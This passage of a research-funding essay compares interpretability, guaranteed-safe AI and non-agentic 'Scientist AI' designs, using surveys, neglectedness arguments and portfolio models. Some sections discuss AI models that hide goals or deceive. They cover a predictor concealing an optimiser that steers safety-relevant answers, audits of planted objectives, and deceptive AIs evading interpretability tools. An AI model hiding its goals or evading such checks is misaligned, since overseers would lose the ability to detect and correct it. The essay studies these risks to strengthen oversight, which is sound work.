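*BlockCert* (2025) points out that interpretability researchers rarely publish results in a form that others can verify. Verification tools could help, and they have already exposed a weakness in one common method.

To find a circuit, researchers often remove parts of a network and check on some sample inputs that the rest still gives similar answers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares this with a method that keeps a circuit only if a verifier proves that it agrees with the network, within a set tolerance, for every small change to the chosen images. On four standard image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling passed this stricter test. The circuits found with the verifier all passed and were only slightly larger.

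Finding a circuit by sampling took less than a second, while finding a proved one took between 3 and 50 minutes. The networks were small, and Hadad and colleagues say that current verifiers remain limited for the most advanced models. Their result is still a useful warning, because even in a small network a circuit that looks right on sampled inputs can easily be wrong on nearby inputs, and researchers can't yet run the stricter test on a large network.

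### Looking for goals in a predictor

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 safety case that the predictor's weights could hide an optimiser that gives sensible explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They think this is unlikely, but concede that consequence-invariant training is hard to certify from behaviour alone.

Interpretability researchers could look for such an optimiser directly, but nobody has published an attempt, and LawZero has not yet published results from a full predictor. Auditors have found planted objectives in chatbots, which is mildly encouraging. In the AuditBench experiments, though, tools for reading activations seemed to add little to ordinary questioning.

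In an inexpensive first test, researchers could train 20 small predictors, reward half of them for nudging forecasts towards a chosen outcome, and ask auditors to identify which ones. If the auditors failed, a funder should stop counting on interpretability to catch problems that the safety case misses. Even if they succeeded, they might still miss a goal that developed without anyone deliberately training it in.

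Scientist AI might also make some interpretability work unnecessary, since people could read the Explainer's stated claims without examining the network's internals. Auditing the weights would be most useful for whatever the network computes but can't express in words.

### Putting a predictor inside a guaranteed-safe system

A world model should represent what its builders don't know. Ammann wants the modelling language that ARIA is funding to handle both ordinary probabilities and "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability. The weighted theories that Bengio and colleagues propose could supply at least the ordinary probabilities.

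The two designs also measure harm similarly. One kind of specification Ammann describes limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, much as LawZero's guardrail compares answering with staying silent.

In the heated-tank example, the proof holds only if disturbances never add more than 1 degree a minute. Suppose a predictor estimates a 0.1% chance that a larger disturbance will occur at some point today. If that estimate is right, the chance that the tank overheats today is at most 0.1%.

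This is better than an unexamined assumption, but nobody can prove that the predictor's estimate is right. A stronger guarantee would require the predictor to write its theory as explicit equations for engineers to inspect. That might work for sunlight on a tank but probably not for the tank's operator, and people are the part of the world that guaranteed-safe AI most needs help with. Researchers haven't yet reported building even the simple version.

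### Checking a predictor's answers

Proof tools could help Scientist AI in return. In the 2026 design, the predictor can use a sketch of a proof to judge how likely a conjecture is to be true. Another AI could try to complete the sketch in Lean, and if it succeeded, Lean's kernel would verify the proof, confirming the conjecture. The parts exist, but the safety case reports no experiment that connects them.

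Researchers could also use proofs to test whether the predictor's probabilities are accurate. They could ask it about 1,000 mathematical statements, then have other AIs prove or refute them. If the predictor gave 200 of the statements a probability of about 90%, roughly 180 of those should be true. A good score would be some evidence of honesty, but it would not show that the predictor can predict equally well whether a patch will harm a hospital, because no proof can settle that question.

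### What could sink several agendas at once

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) rates seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail, to see whether several would fail under the same conditions. Combining techniques adds little protection if one condition makes them all fail.

Two of the techniques they assess belong to the agendas compared here. They rate representation engineering (reading and changing concepts in a network's activations) as vulnerable to models that become deceptive early in training and to safety training that generalises badly. They rate Scientist AI as vulnerable because decision-makers may prefer a more capable system that is less safe. The two techniques share no definite weakness in their table, whereas three popular methods that train models on feedback or supervision share five of the seven weaknesses.

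This is a good argument for funding both interpretability and Scientist AI, but a funder should discount it somewhat. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they rate Scientist AI largely as if it will work as designed. For instance, they reason that it won't be deceptive because deception requires agency. LawZero's main remaining task is to show that training really avoids agency. If a hidden goal did develop, deception would threaten both agendas.

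Dung and Mai don't rate guaranteed-safe AI. The table below rates all three agendas. These ratings are judgements based on Dung and Mai's evidence and the evidence in earlier sections.

| Cause of failure | Interpretability | Guaranteed-safe AI | Non-agentic designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers reject the cost or the loss of performance | Low for add-on tools | High for general AI, lower for verified software | Medium for a guardrail, high for a replacement |
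| "Harm" or "deception" means something different to the system than to people | High | High for general AI, low for software | High |
| An AI hides its goals | High | Low if people check the specifications | Low if the design works, otherwise high |
| AI improves faster than the method | Medium | High for general AI | High |
| Too few specialists or too little computing | Medium | Medium | High |

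The low rating for adoption in the interpretability column needs a qualification, because a probe costs little to run but acting on what it finds can be expensive. If a company sees signs of deception a week before a release, competition pushes it to explain the result away rather than delay. The same pressure discourages companies from using gatekeepers or non-agentic AI, so fierce competition could weaken all three agendas together. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly financed projects are better placed to pay for safety because they face less of this pressure. LawZero's government backing fits that suggestion, but a public project can't make companies use what it builds.

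A deeper problem is that all three agendas rely on concepts that may not match human ones. An interpretability researcher who labels a feature "deception" assumes that the network's concept is close to ours. A guaranteed-safe system needs a specification of harm, and a Scientist AI guardrail needs to understand what "harm" means. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem", but they argue that theirs can be imperfect because training never rewards the predictor for avoiding or causing harm. This keeps the predictor from optimising for a bad definition, but the guardrail would still let through any harm the definition missed. Verified software mostly avoids this problem because "no access without a valid password" is much easier to define than "no harm".

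### Layers of one defence, or rivals for the same staff?

Suppose an AI agent proposes a patch for a hospital's computers. A probe could check the agent's activations for signs of deception, a non-agentic predictor could estimate the chance that the patch disrupts the hospital, and a verifier could check a proof that the patch meets its specification. An honest agent can write a harmful patch by mistake, and a patch that meets its specification can still disrupt another program, so on a task like this each agenda could catch problems the others miss.

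A non-agentic design meant to replace today's agents is more like a reserve than a layer of protection, because it gives no protection until developers switch to it. Dung and Mai recommend keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. They think Scientist AI, one such design, might be compatible with current training methods, but say that finding out will take substantial research. A funder should therefore value a replacement design by the chance that developers will need to switch to it and be able to do so in time.

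Even useful layers can compete for researchers while people are still developing them, and how much they compete depends on who would do the work. An interpretability team is unlikely to hire a specialist in formal proof, but a machine-learning engineer could easily work for either that team or LawZero. If LawZero hired 20 engineers and 8 of them would otherwise have joined interpretability teams, interpretability would lose only those 8. Nobody seems to have measured the real proportion, but a funder could estimate it by asking applicants where else they had applied.

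Inside the leading companies, interpretability competes mostly with other kinds of safety work. Arb Research lists no safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic for guaranteed-safe AI or non-agentic designs, so more staff for interpretability would probably come from teams that test or monitor models. Competition for computing power would be worse if LawZero trained a large predictor from scratch, since that could take far more computing power than most interpretability experiments or proofs.

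The overlap among senior people is easier to see. Bengio, Tegmark and Ammann co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and Tegmark also worked on extracting programs from networks. LawZero's 2026 safety case has 16 authors, four of whom list an affiliation with Arb Research, whose review supplies many of the headcounts for these agendas. This overlap makes collaboration easier, but it also makes agreement between the agendas weaker evidence than it looks. If these researchers share a mistaken assumption, several projects may depend on it.

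### How the links should change a split

Two agendas are complements if success in one makes work on the other more valuable. Suppose researchers have a 2% chance of learning to convert a general AI into code by 2031, and that the code is useless without a suitable verifier. Work that raises the chance of having the verifier from 50% to 70% then adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success. If the chance of converting the AI were 20%, the same work would add 4 points.

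At present the lower figure is more realistic, so the funder shouldn't move much money between agendas because of these links. But the links justify small grants for experiments that could change the numbers, such as the audit of 20 predictors or an attempt to extract and verify one useful part of a language model. If such an experiment succeeded, the funder would have reason to spend more on both agendas involved.

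When two agendas could fail for the same reason, the case for splitting money between them is weaker, and it may be better to fund work on the shared problem. Suppose guaranteed-safe AI and a non-agentic replacement both depend on developers' willingness to adopt a new design, and there is a 40% chance they would adopt one, however good it was. Splitting a grant between the two leaves a 60% chance that developers would reject both. Work that raised the chance of adoption to 50%, perhaps by helping a government write rules that require safety evidence, would raise the expected value of each by a quarter. A funder who already supports both might do better to spend the next grant on that work than on a third design.

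## Decide which agenda is most neglected

"Neglected" has several meanings, and they point to different agendas. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) lists three that are common among effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. A cause can be called neglected if more money would let promising projects go ahead, if you care about it much more than the rest of society does, or if few people work on it and little money goes to it now. The first meaning matters most for a grant, but the third is far easier to measure, so people often use it instead.

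"Neglected" can also mean that an agenda is unlikely to attract other funders, or that nobody has tested how promising it is. The answers in the table are judgements.

| Meaning of "most neglected" | Answer in late 2026 | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest people | Non-agentic designs | The range overlaps with that for guaranteed-safe AI |
| Least money promised | Guaranteed-safe AI | LawZero's C$300 million is a maximum |
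| Least money for its useful openings | Guaranteed-safe AI, especially specifications | Nobody has counted the openings |
| Least likely to attract other funders | Guaranteed-safe AI, especially specifications | ARIA pays for some of this work until the end of 2027 |
| Least tested | Non-agentic designs | LawZero could publish experiments at any time |

Before Canada and Germany committed to LawZero in September 2026, non-agentic designs probably came first in the second row too. Their announcement changed the ranking but not how promising the research was.

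Some agendas may also look more neglected than they are because of how people count research. Arb Research admits that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already write up as a paper. A design still being developed in private documents is easy to miss.

### Does interpretability get too much?

Critics of the field's spending on interpretability make three complaints. The first is that researchers choose it for the wrong reasons. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) suspect that people prefer interpretability and model evaluations because progress there is more tangible, measurable and prestigious. They call these approaches "something of a local optimum", meaning better than similar options but not the best overall. All three work at AE Studio, which pursues unpopular approaches, so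 they have an interest in this conclusion.

Another complaint is that interpretability doesn't produce useful results. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that researchers have been trying to reverse-engineer networks for over a decade. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* considers the ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejects nearly all of them, though its author admits overstating some claims to start a discussion. The essay also lists agendas it considers better, but one reader objected that it mostly asserts their value instead of arguing for it. That is a serious gap, because a funder who moves money out of interpretability has to choose where else to put it, and needs a reason to think the new agenda is underrated.

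The last complaint is that interpretability research could do harm. *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety*, based on a talk at MIT, predicts that most of this research will make AI more capable without improving oversight. If so, companies' willingness to pay for it is a bad sign. Most safety researchers don't seem to see this risk as a reason to stop. In the AE Studio survey, respondents generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities.

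Even a funder who rejects all three complaints has a reason to give less to some interpretability work. A company that needs a probe to monitor its own agents will probably build one anyway, so a grant for a similar probe may add very little.

### Is interpretability still too small?

Amodei calls working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance" and urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more into it. Interpretability is a small field compared with AI development. The leading AI companies employed more than 17,000 people in 2025, at least 19 for every person working on interpretability anywhere. But every safety agenda looks neglected by that comparison, and guaranteed-safe AI and non-agentic AI look more neglected than interpretability. The comparison is a good argument for a larger safety budget, but not for giving interpretability a larger share of it.

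Money for guaranteed-safe AI and non-agentic designs doesn't have to come from interpretability. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at the large companies, work on adjusting models by training them on better outputs. Those companies could reassign staff to the other two agendas, though a foundation couldn't.

The case for full reverse-engineering is stronger. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* suggests counting the effort that goes into a particular solution as well as the effort that goes into the whole problem. Arb's estimate of 100–200 FTEs for reverse-engineering dates from late 2025, about when Google DeepMind's team announced its move to practical problems and a year before Anthropic's team described a similar shift, so the number may well be lower now. In Wiblin's summary, Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda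 moved from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That is a sensible trade for one team, but if every team makes it, hardly anyone will be left pursuing the less likely but larger payoff.

On the other hand, these teams know the work better than almost anyone, and their decision to do less of it counts against reverse-engineering more than if nobody had tried it. How much more depends on when and why each team moved. Google DeepMind's team announced its decision ten months before the first of the new results suggesting that single neurons are readable, so it couldn't take them into account. Anthropic's team could, since its own researchers had published some of them in November 2026. But it shifted partly because newer models do reasoning that they don't write down, which makes practical tools urgent but doesn't make reverse-engineering hopeless.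 A funder who gives more weight to late deadlines than Anthropic does could reasonably keep paying for reverse-engineering.

### What other funders will leave out

Companies pay for verified software because break-ins are expensive. A power company might buy a firewall with a proof that nobody gets in without valid credentials, but it has no reason to pay for a specification of what it means for an AI assistant to manipulate someone. Every company could also use a safety specification once it was published, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Growing demand for proofs could therefore leave work on safety specifications, the part of guaranteed-safe AI that matters most for AI safety, as short of money as before. Once ARIA's programme ends, somebody else will have to fund that work.

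Not every neglected specification project is worth funding. Specifications of harm for a general AI get little money partly because nobody knows how to write them. Specifications for bounded systems, such as a DNA synthesiser or a drug factory, are a better choice because engineers can tell whether they are making progress on them.

Until governments stepped in, non-agentic designs depended on a few philanthropists, and most of the work could have ended if one or two of them had changed their minds. LawZero now needs ordinary grants much less, but nearly all the work on Scientist AI still depends on LawZero. Hardly anyone else is ready to train a predictor from scratch if LawZero hires badly or puts all its effort into a guardrail adapted from an existing language model. LawZero would also be judging its own design, and an independent group that tested the design could be badly neglected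 even while LawZero was well funded.

Starting such a group would be expensive. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) describes animal-welfare problems that almost nobody was working on, such as the treatment of fish used as bait. He first saw the lack of competition as an advantage, then realised it was also a disadvantage because work on a new cause has set-up costs. A second Scientist AI group would have to build its own program for sorting facts from claims, and train its own models, before it learned anything. Paying an existing university team to test the parts that LawZero is willing to share would cost much less.

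### What researchers say in surveys

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, made the most detailed attempt to rank research areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 did so. They encouraged respondents to rate only areas they knew. Respondents scored importance by how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage). They scored tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey team multiplied each area's average importance and tractability scores to rank the 76 areas with enough answers.

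| Research area | Rank of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Ratings of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

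The tractability question is valuable because it is about extra money, so the answers roughly indicate marginal return. They support the move towards practical interpretability, which ranked far above the analysis of features and circuits. They also suggest that "interpretability" is too broad a category to call either crowded or neglected.

A single rating can change an area's rank considerably, though. If one of the seven people who rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis had answered 5 instead of 1, that area would have risen from 60th to 49th. The two-year limit also counts against slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. None of the areas is a non-agentic design. The closest is probably eliciting latent knowledge, which is also a problem for Scientist AI.

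Experts disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area, with some giving very high scores and others very low ones. This disagreement should interest a funder more than the area's middling rank, because it is worth finding out which experts are right. There would be little reason to look further if they had all given the area a 3.

The AE Studio survey was larger but less selective. Berg and colleagues recruited about 125 alignment researchers in 2024, mostly through a post on the forum LessWrong. These researchers were most excited about evaluations and interpretability, and least excited about theoretical work, which included provably safe designs. But they also tended to think that the field was not on track to solve alignment and that existing agendas covered the possible approaches poorly. These views are compatible, because someone can believe that interpretability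 is the best place for their own work and still want other people to try something else.

Two smaller studies add limited evidence. *Big picture AI safety introduction* reports interviews with 17 safety experts, who named interpretability among the most promising directions, along with evaluations and governance. In CaML's 2026 poll, *What is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of voters from the wider community agreed that deceptive AIs would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. A panel of 14 researchers was almost evenly divided, averaging +0.4 on a scale from –5 to +5. Anyone could vote in the community poll, and much of the panel specialises in extreme suffering or animal welfare. Someone could also doubt that interpretability tools will catch every deceptive AI without wanting to spend less on them.

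None of these surveys included a direct choice between the three agendas. A funder could cheaply ask 100 safety researchers how they would divide an extra $10 million between them, and which of the three, if any, they work on. Answers from people who work on none of the three would be the most useful.

### When neglect is a warning

An agenda may be neglected because others overlooked it, or because they examined it and decided against it. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 50% chance of being promising before learning how little money it gets. Suppose also that other funders have examined it, and would leave a promising agenda short of money 30% of the time and an unpromising one 90% of the time. Learning that the agenda is short of money should lower the funder's estimate to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%. If the other funders had never examined it, they would have left it short of money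 whether or not it was promising, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

Other funders' aims also matter. If they had the same aims and information as the funder, they would already have moved money to wherever the next dollar did the most good, and the size of an agenda would be no guide to where to give. AI companies have different aims, so their decision not to pay for something that protects the public but earns nothing is weak evidence about its value. A rejection by a foundation that shares the funder's aims is much stronger evidence.

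*Against neglectedness* adds that small budgets are misleading when progress does little good until all the parts work together. For example, a gatekeeper might need a specification, a world model and a verifier, each costing $20 million. The first $40 million would then buy no protection. A funder with $5 million might achieve nothing by joining such a project early, even if few others were involved. The essay also argues that neglect is weaker evidence than even a brief look at the work. That seems right, so a funder should use neglect mainly to decide which proposals to examine first.

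A few questions help to distinguish an opportunity from a warning:

- **Who turned this down, and why?** "We don't fund mathematics" is no reason for concern, but "we couldn't see how it would ever work on a large model" is.
- **Would the cause of the neglect also make the work less useful?** According to *Neglectedness is not enough*, neglect points to a good opportunity only if its cause has nothing to do with the work's relevance or tractability. Difficulty in publishing usually passes this test, and the lack of any definition of harm fails it. The cause can also show what to pay for. If researchers avoid an agenda because they can't afford the computing, salaries alone won't help.
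- **Did people leave after trying, or never start?** If they left, ask what they learned and whether anything has changed since.
- **Which good applicants went without money last year?** If there were none, the agenda may need training and senior supervisors before it needs larger grants.
- **Who would pay if this funder didn't?** If a company or government would probably do so within a year, the grant buys only a few months.

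By these tests, specifications for bounded systems look like the best neglected opportunity, because engineers can make progress on them and few companies have a reason to fund them. An independent test of LawZero's predictor comes second, mainly because it depends on LawZero's cooperation. Full reverse-engineering is harder to judge until someone has checked the new neuron results. A gatekeeper for general AI also has very little funding, but the critics' reasons for avoiding it also give funders reason to be careful.

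## Compute a split for the whole field

To turn estimates for the three agendas into a split, a funder must judge how quickly the value of extra work falls as an agenda grows, and how likely the agendas are to fail together. Rough judgments of both are enough to tell which agendas should grow.

### Two chances or one better chance

Suppose, for illustration, that one agenda has a 20% chance of success at its current level of effort, and the field receives enough new money to double that effort. Doubling it would raise the chance to 28%. Spending the money on a second agenda instead would leave the first at 20% and give the second a 15% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.80 × 0.85 = 68%, so the chance that at least one works is 32%. Funding both is therefore better than doubling the first, even though the second is less likely to succeed.

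If the second agenda can succeed only when the first does, it adds nothing. The split then gives 20%, and concentrating on the first agenda wins with 28%. Between these extremes,

chance that at least one works = 20% + 15% – chance that both work

so the split wins as long as the chance that both work is below 7%. A funder can put this to a specialist as a question: if the first agenda turned out to work, how likely would the second be to work too? Below 35%, it is better to split.

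Shared obstacles can push the second agenda's chance of working, given that the first works, above 35%. Suppose again that both agendas depend on a 40% chance that developers will adopt a new design, and that they are otherwise independent. If the first works, developers must have been willing to switch, so the second's chance rises from 15% to 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 37.5%. Splitting then gives a 27.5% chance that at least one works, slightly worse than concentrating. This is a reason not to treat a gatekeeper for general AI and a non-agentic replacement for agents as two separate hedges.

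Even a funder who cares only about the average outcome should prefer research projects that are unlikely to fail together. An investor who diversifies often accepts a lower expected return in exchange for a steadier one, but Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, explain why research is different. When several teams work on the same problem, society benefits mainly from the best result, and a second discovery of the same thing adds little. This preference doesn't hold for work with increasing returns, where one large project can achieve more than two half-sized ones. Safety tools don't fit the model perfectly, because two imperfect monitors can catch more than the better one alone, but this strengthens the case for variety.

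### Diminishing returns and ambitious researchers

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks how a community of chemists should divide itself between two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. In one version of his model,

chance that a method succeeds with n people = p × (1 – e^(–kn))

where p is the method's chance with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their chances add up.

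With 100 researchers, a k of 0.03, and two methods with a p of 40% and 20%, the chance of success is 38% if everyone uses the better method. The best split is 62 people on the better method and 38 on the other, which raises the chance to 47%. If k is 0.005, all 100 should use the better method, because it is still far enough from its limit that the hundredth person adds more there than the first would add to the other method.

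Kitcher also asks how researchers would divide themselves if they only wanted to win a prize. If everyone who uses the successful method is equally likely to win, some people would leave the crowded method for better odds. With the same numbers and a k of 0.03, they would settle at 80 and 20, for a 45% chance of success. Ambition gets them most of the way to the best split, but it leaves the less popular method with too few people. Dasgupta and Maskin find a similar bias. A team that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that one of them succeeds, but it gains nothing if the rival wins. They conclude that academics "work on projects which are far too similar". A funder should therefore not assume that researchers' own choices have produced the right split, and should lean somewhat towards the less popular agendas.

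### Running several attempts at once

Uncertainty about which approach will work is a stronger reason to spread effort when time is short. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended that the US Air Force run parallel projects when it wanted a large advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells an example that Nelson published in 1961. The air force wants a new fighter, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each has a 40% chance of revealing a good design that needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. A second prototype lowers the total to $88 million and about 51 months. A third cuts the time to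 about 46 months but raises the cost to about $91 million, which is worth paying if each month saved is worth $1 million.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. Building up to three prototypes in turn, and stopping at the first good one, costs about $80 million on average but takes about 66 months. A funder who was sure the deadline was decades away could save money by trying safety agendas in turn. But if there is a good chance of a deadline by 2031, there may not be time to start a second agenda after the first fails.

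The effort to build the atomic bomb shows how unreliable early rankings can be. American officials at first backed five ways of producing the bomb's fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. According to Scherer, their ranking changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation, one of the two favourites in December 1941, proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. The comparison has limits, because a wartime government could afford to back nearly every method and it was obvious whether one had worked, while safety researchers have less money and may not be able to tell whether an approach has succeeded.

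### Different assumptions about future AI

Krakovna also applies her case for covering different assumptions about future AI to controversial work. She valued the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the mathematical foundations of safe AI, partly because no other group shared its combination of assumptions.

This argument depends on how likely each assumption is, and the odds have changed since 2017. An AI that becomes dangerous in 2028 will almost certainly be a trained neural network much like today's, so methods for studying existing networks should apply to it. This is less certain for an AI that becomes dangerous in 2036, so a funder who expects dangerous AI later has more reason to cover other possibilities.

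### Why each doubling may be worth about the same

The portfolio argument doesn't settle the size of each share, so a funder also needs a rule for how fast returns diminish. In essays for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt derives one for problems so unfamiliar that nobody knows even roughly how much work they need. Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 person-years, and each tenfold range in between is equally likely to contain the answer. Then

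chance of success by z person-years = ln(z ÷ 10) ÷ ln(10,000 ÷ 10)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The chance is one third after 100 person-years and two thirds after 1,000. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points, whether it takes the total from 50 to 100 or from 500 to 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields behave similarly if they contain many problems whose difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with their value. Researchers solve the easy problems early, and each later success takes more work. As evidence, Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the US each year has stayed roughly level while research spending has grown exponentially.

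The rule is an approximation. Cotton-Barratt expects higher returns at the start of a field and lower ones near its end, and cites a study in which progress in young fields grew more like the square root of effort. The rule also fails if a project needs a lot of routine work before it can succeed.

### Shares that match the weights

Let x be the number of people in an agenda and w its weight, which measures how much the world gains each time that number doubles. Under logarithmic returns, the total value of the three agendas is

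w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + w₃ ln x₃

plus a constant. One more person in an agenda adds about w/x. If w/x is higher in one agenda than in another, moving a person to the first raises the total. No move helps once

w₁/x₁ = w₂/x₂ = w₃/x₃

which means that each agenda's share of the people equals its share of the total weight. With weights of 6, 3 and 1, the best split is 60%, 30% and 10%.

Besides an agenda's importance, its weight has to include the chance that extra work produces a method in time, the chance that developers use it, and the share of the risk it would remove. The simplest way to estimate the weight is to ask by how many percentage points the chance of catastrophe would fall if effort on the agenda doubled. The answers will differ by deadline, as in this illustrative table.

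| Fall in the chance of catastrophe if effort doubled, in percentage points | 2028 deadline | 2031 deadline | 2036 deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Non-agentic designs | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Interpretability gets the highest numbers because companies already use its partial tools. Later deadlines narrow the gap somewhat because they give the hedges time to mature.

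An approach's weight is the sum of the numbers in its row, each multiplied by the chance of that deadline. With chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, interpretability's weight is 0.60 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 1.20. The same calculation gives 0.20 for guaranteed-safe AI and 0.26 for non-agentic designs. Dividing each weight by the total of 1.66 gives the shares in the second row below. The last row uses the midpoints of the working ranges for late 2026, which are 600, 100 and 45 people.

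| Chances of a 2028, 2031 and 2036 deadline | Interpretability | Guaranteed-safe AI | Non-agentic designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, 10%, 5% | 78% | 10% | 12% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 65% | 14% | 21% |
| Present split | 81% | 13% | 6% |

Interpretability should have most of the people in every row, and non-agentic designs should have at least twice their current share. Changing the timelines moves the split less than you might expect, because even a funder who puts 85% probability on 2028 gets some value from the later dates.

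The shape of the returns matters more. If returns in all three agendas grew with the square root of their size instead of the logarithm, and doubling each from its present size were worth the same as before, the share for non-agentic designs in the second row would be 35% instead of 16%, because the value of each additional person would fall more slowly.

### Where the next person should go

Funders can rarely move people who already have jobs, so they are usually deciding where to add the next person. That person belongs in the agenda with the highest weight divided by existing effort. If one agenda has 600 people and another has 50, the next person belongs in the larger one only if its weight is more than 600 ÷ 50 = 12 times as great, because doubling the larger agenda takes 12 times as many people and so has to achieve 12 times as much.

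The counts are uncertain, partly because they rely on Arb Research's rough guesses. Interpretability has 300 to 900 people and non-agentic designs have 30 to 60, so interpretability has 5 to 30 times as many. In the example with deadline chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, its weight is only 4.6 times as great, so the next person should go to non-agentic designs even if the ratio of people is as low as 5. At the midpoints of the two counts, that person would add nearly three times as much there as in interpretability.

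The comparison with guaranteed-safe AI is much closer. Interpretability has 6 times the weight of guaranteed-safe AI and is between 2 and 18 times as large. At the midpoints of the size estimates, it is 6 times as large, so the next person would add the same in either agenda. If the chances of the three deadlines are 30%, 40% and 30%, interpretability has 4.5 times the weight, and at the same midpoints the next person would add more in guaranteed-safe AI.

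A funder should also count people someone else has already promised to pay. In the example, non-agentic designs would need about 85 more people before their advantage over interpretability disappeared. LawZero's executive director has said it could grow from roughly 40 staff to 100 within a year, which would add about 60 of those 85 people without any new funder. The next person would then add only about 1.2 times as much in non-agentic designs as in interpretability, and uncertainty about the weights could easily reverse that order.

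### Does a donor need to diversify?

A donor who wants to do as much expected good as possible might object that they have no reason to split their money. *The one charity theorem* gives the mathematical argument. Over a small enough sum, the benefit from each option rises almost in proportion to the money given, so the donor does best by giving everything to the option whose benefit rises fastest. This holds even if the donor is unsure which option that is, because they can act on a best guess. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, adds that people shouldn't be averse to risk when they choose on behalf of others, and that the best reasons for spreading money apply mainly to large grant-making institutions.

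The objection is correct, but it concerns one donor's money, not the split for the field. In the example with a 32% chance, splitting was better because it had the higher expected value. A donor should spread money only if the donation is large enough to change which agenda would gain most from another researcher. A donor who could pay for five people should put all five on the agenda where they would add most, but one who could pay for 200 would use up that agenda's advantage partway through and should then start funding the next best.

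### When a few people achieve nothing

A marginal rule can fail badly when work produces results only above a certain size. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer who wants to clear a rock that is too heavy for one person but not for two. If the farmer judges workers by what the first one achieves alone, they all look useless, and the rock stays in the field. The farmer should compare what groups of different sizes could do. Côté and Steuwer concede that donors seldom have enough information to do this well.

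In one version of Kitcher's model, a method also makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people. If the whole workforce is no bigger than one method needs to reach its full potential, everybody should join the better method. Even when it would be best to split people between two methods, the community can get stuck on one, because a single person who switches can't achieve much alone. Kitcher suggests that the head of a laboratory can solve this by moving a whole team at once, and a funder can solve it by paying for a team.

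Suppose a second group working on non-agentic designs would need 30 people to train and test a predictor, and a funder can pay for 40. If the funder pays for 20 people in the group and spends the rest on specifications, the group will be too small to train and test the predictor, and the funder will get only the specifications. The funder should either pay for all 30 people or not fund the group.

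Minimum scale matters less for the three agendas as a whole, since each already has enough people to publish useful work. It matters most for expensive projects within them, such as training a large predictor. It also matters less to a small donor who is one of many. *The one charity theorem* uses the example of a Kickstarter project, which receives nothing unless pledges reach its goal. One backer can't tell whether the total will fall just short, so each extra dollar has a small chance of being the one that reaches the goal, and the expected value of a pledge rises fairly smoothly with its size. That reasoning fails if the donor knows that nobody else intends to contribute.

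### Are invented weights worse than none?

The weights in these tables are guesses, and a share of 72% looks more exact than it is. Kitcher faced the same complaint about the probabilities in his model. He answered that scientists already judge that a method has too many or too few people, or that it won't get far without more, and that numbers idealise those judgements. Splitting effort equally to avoid choosing weights still assumes, under this rule, that the weights are equal, which few people believe. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) likewise said that its policy of backing several worldviews at once did not mean dividing resources evenly between them.

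Under logarithmic returns, moderate errors in the weights also do little damage. Suppose a funder who controlled the whole field used the 72/12/16 split, but the right deadline chances were 30%, 40% and 30%. The mistake would do about as much damage as losing 1% of the researchers. If non-agentic designs deserved twice the weight, the loss would be about 4%. An equal split would be equivalent to losing 27%. Similarly, in Scherer's simulations of research programmes with uncertain results, profits were much more sensitive to the total number of experiments than to how a planner spread them over time.

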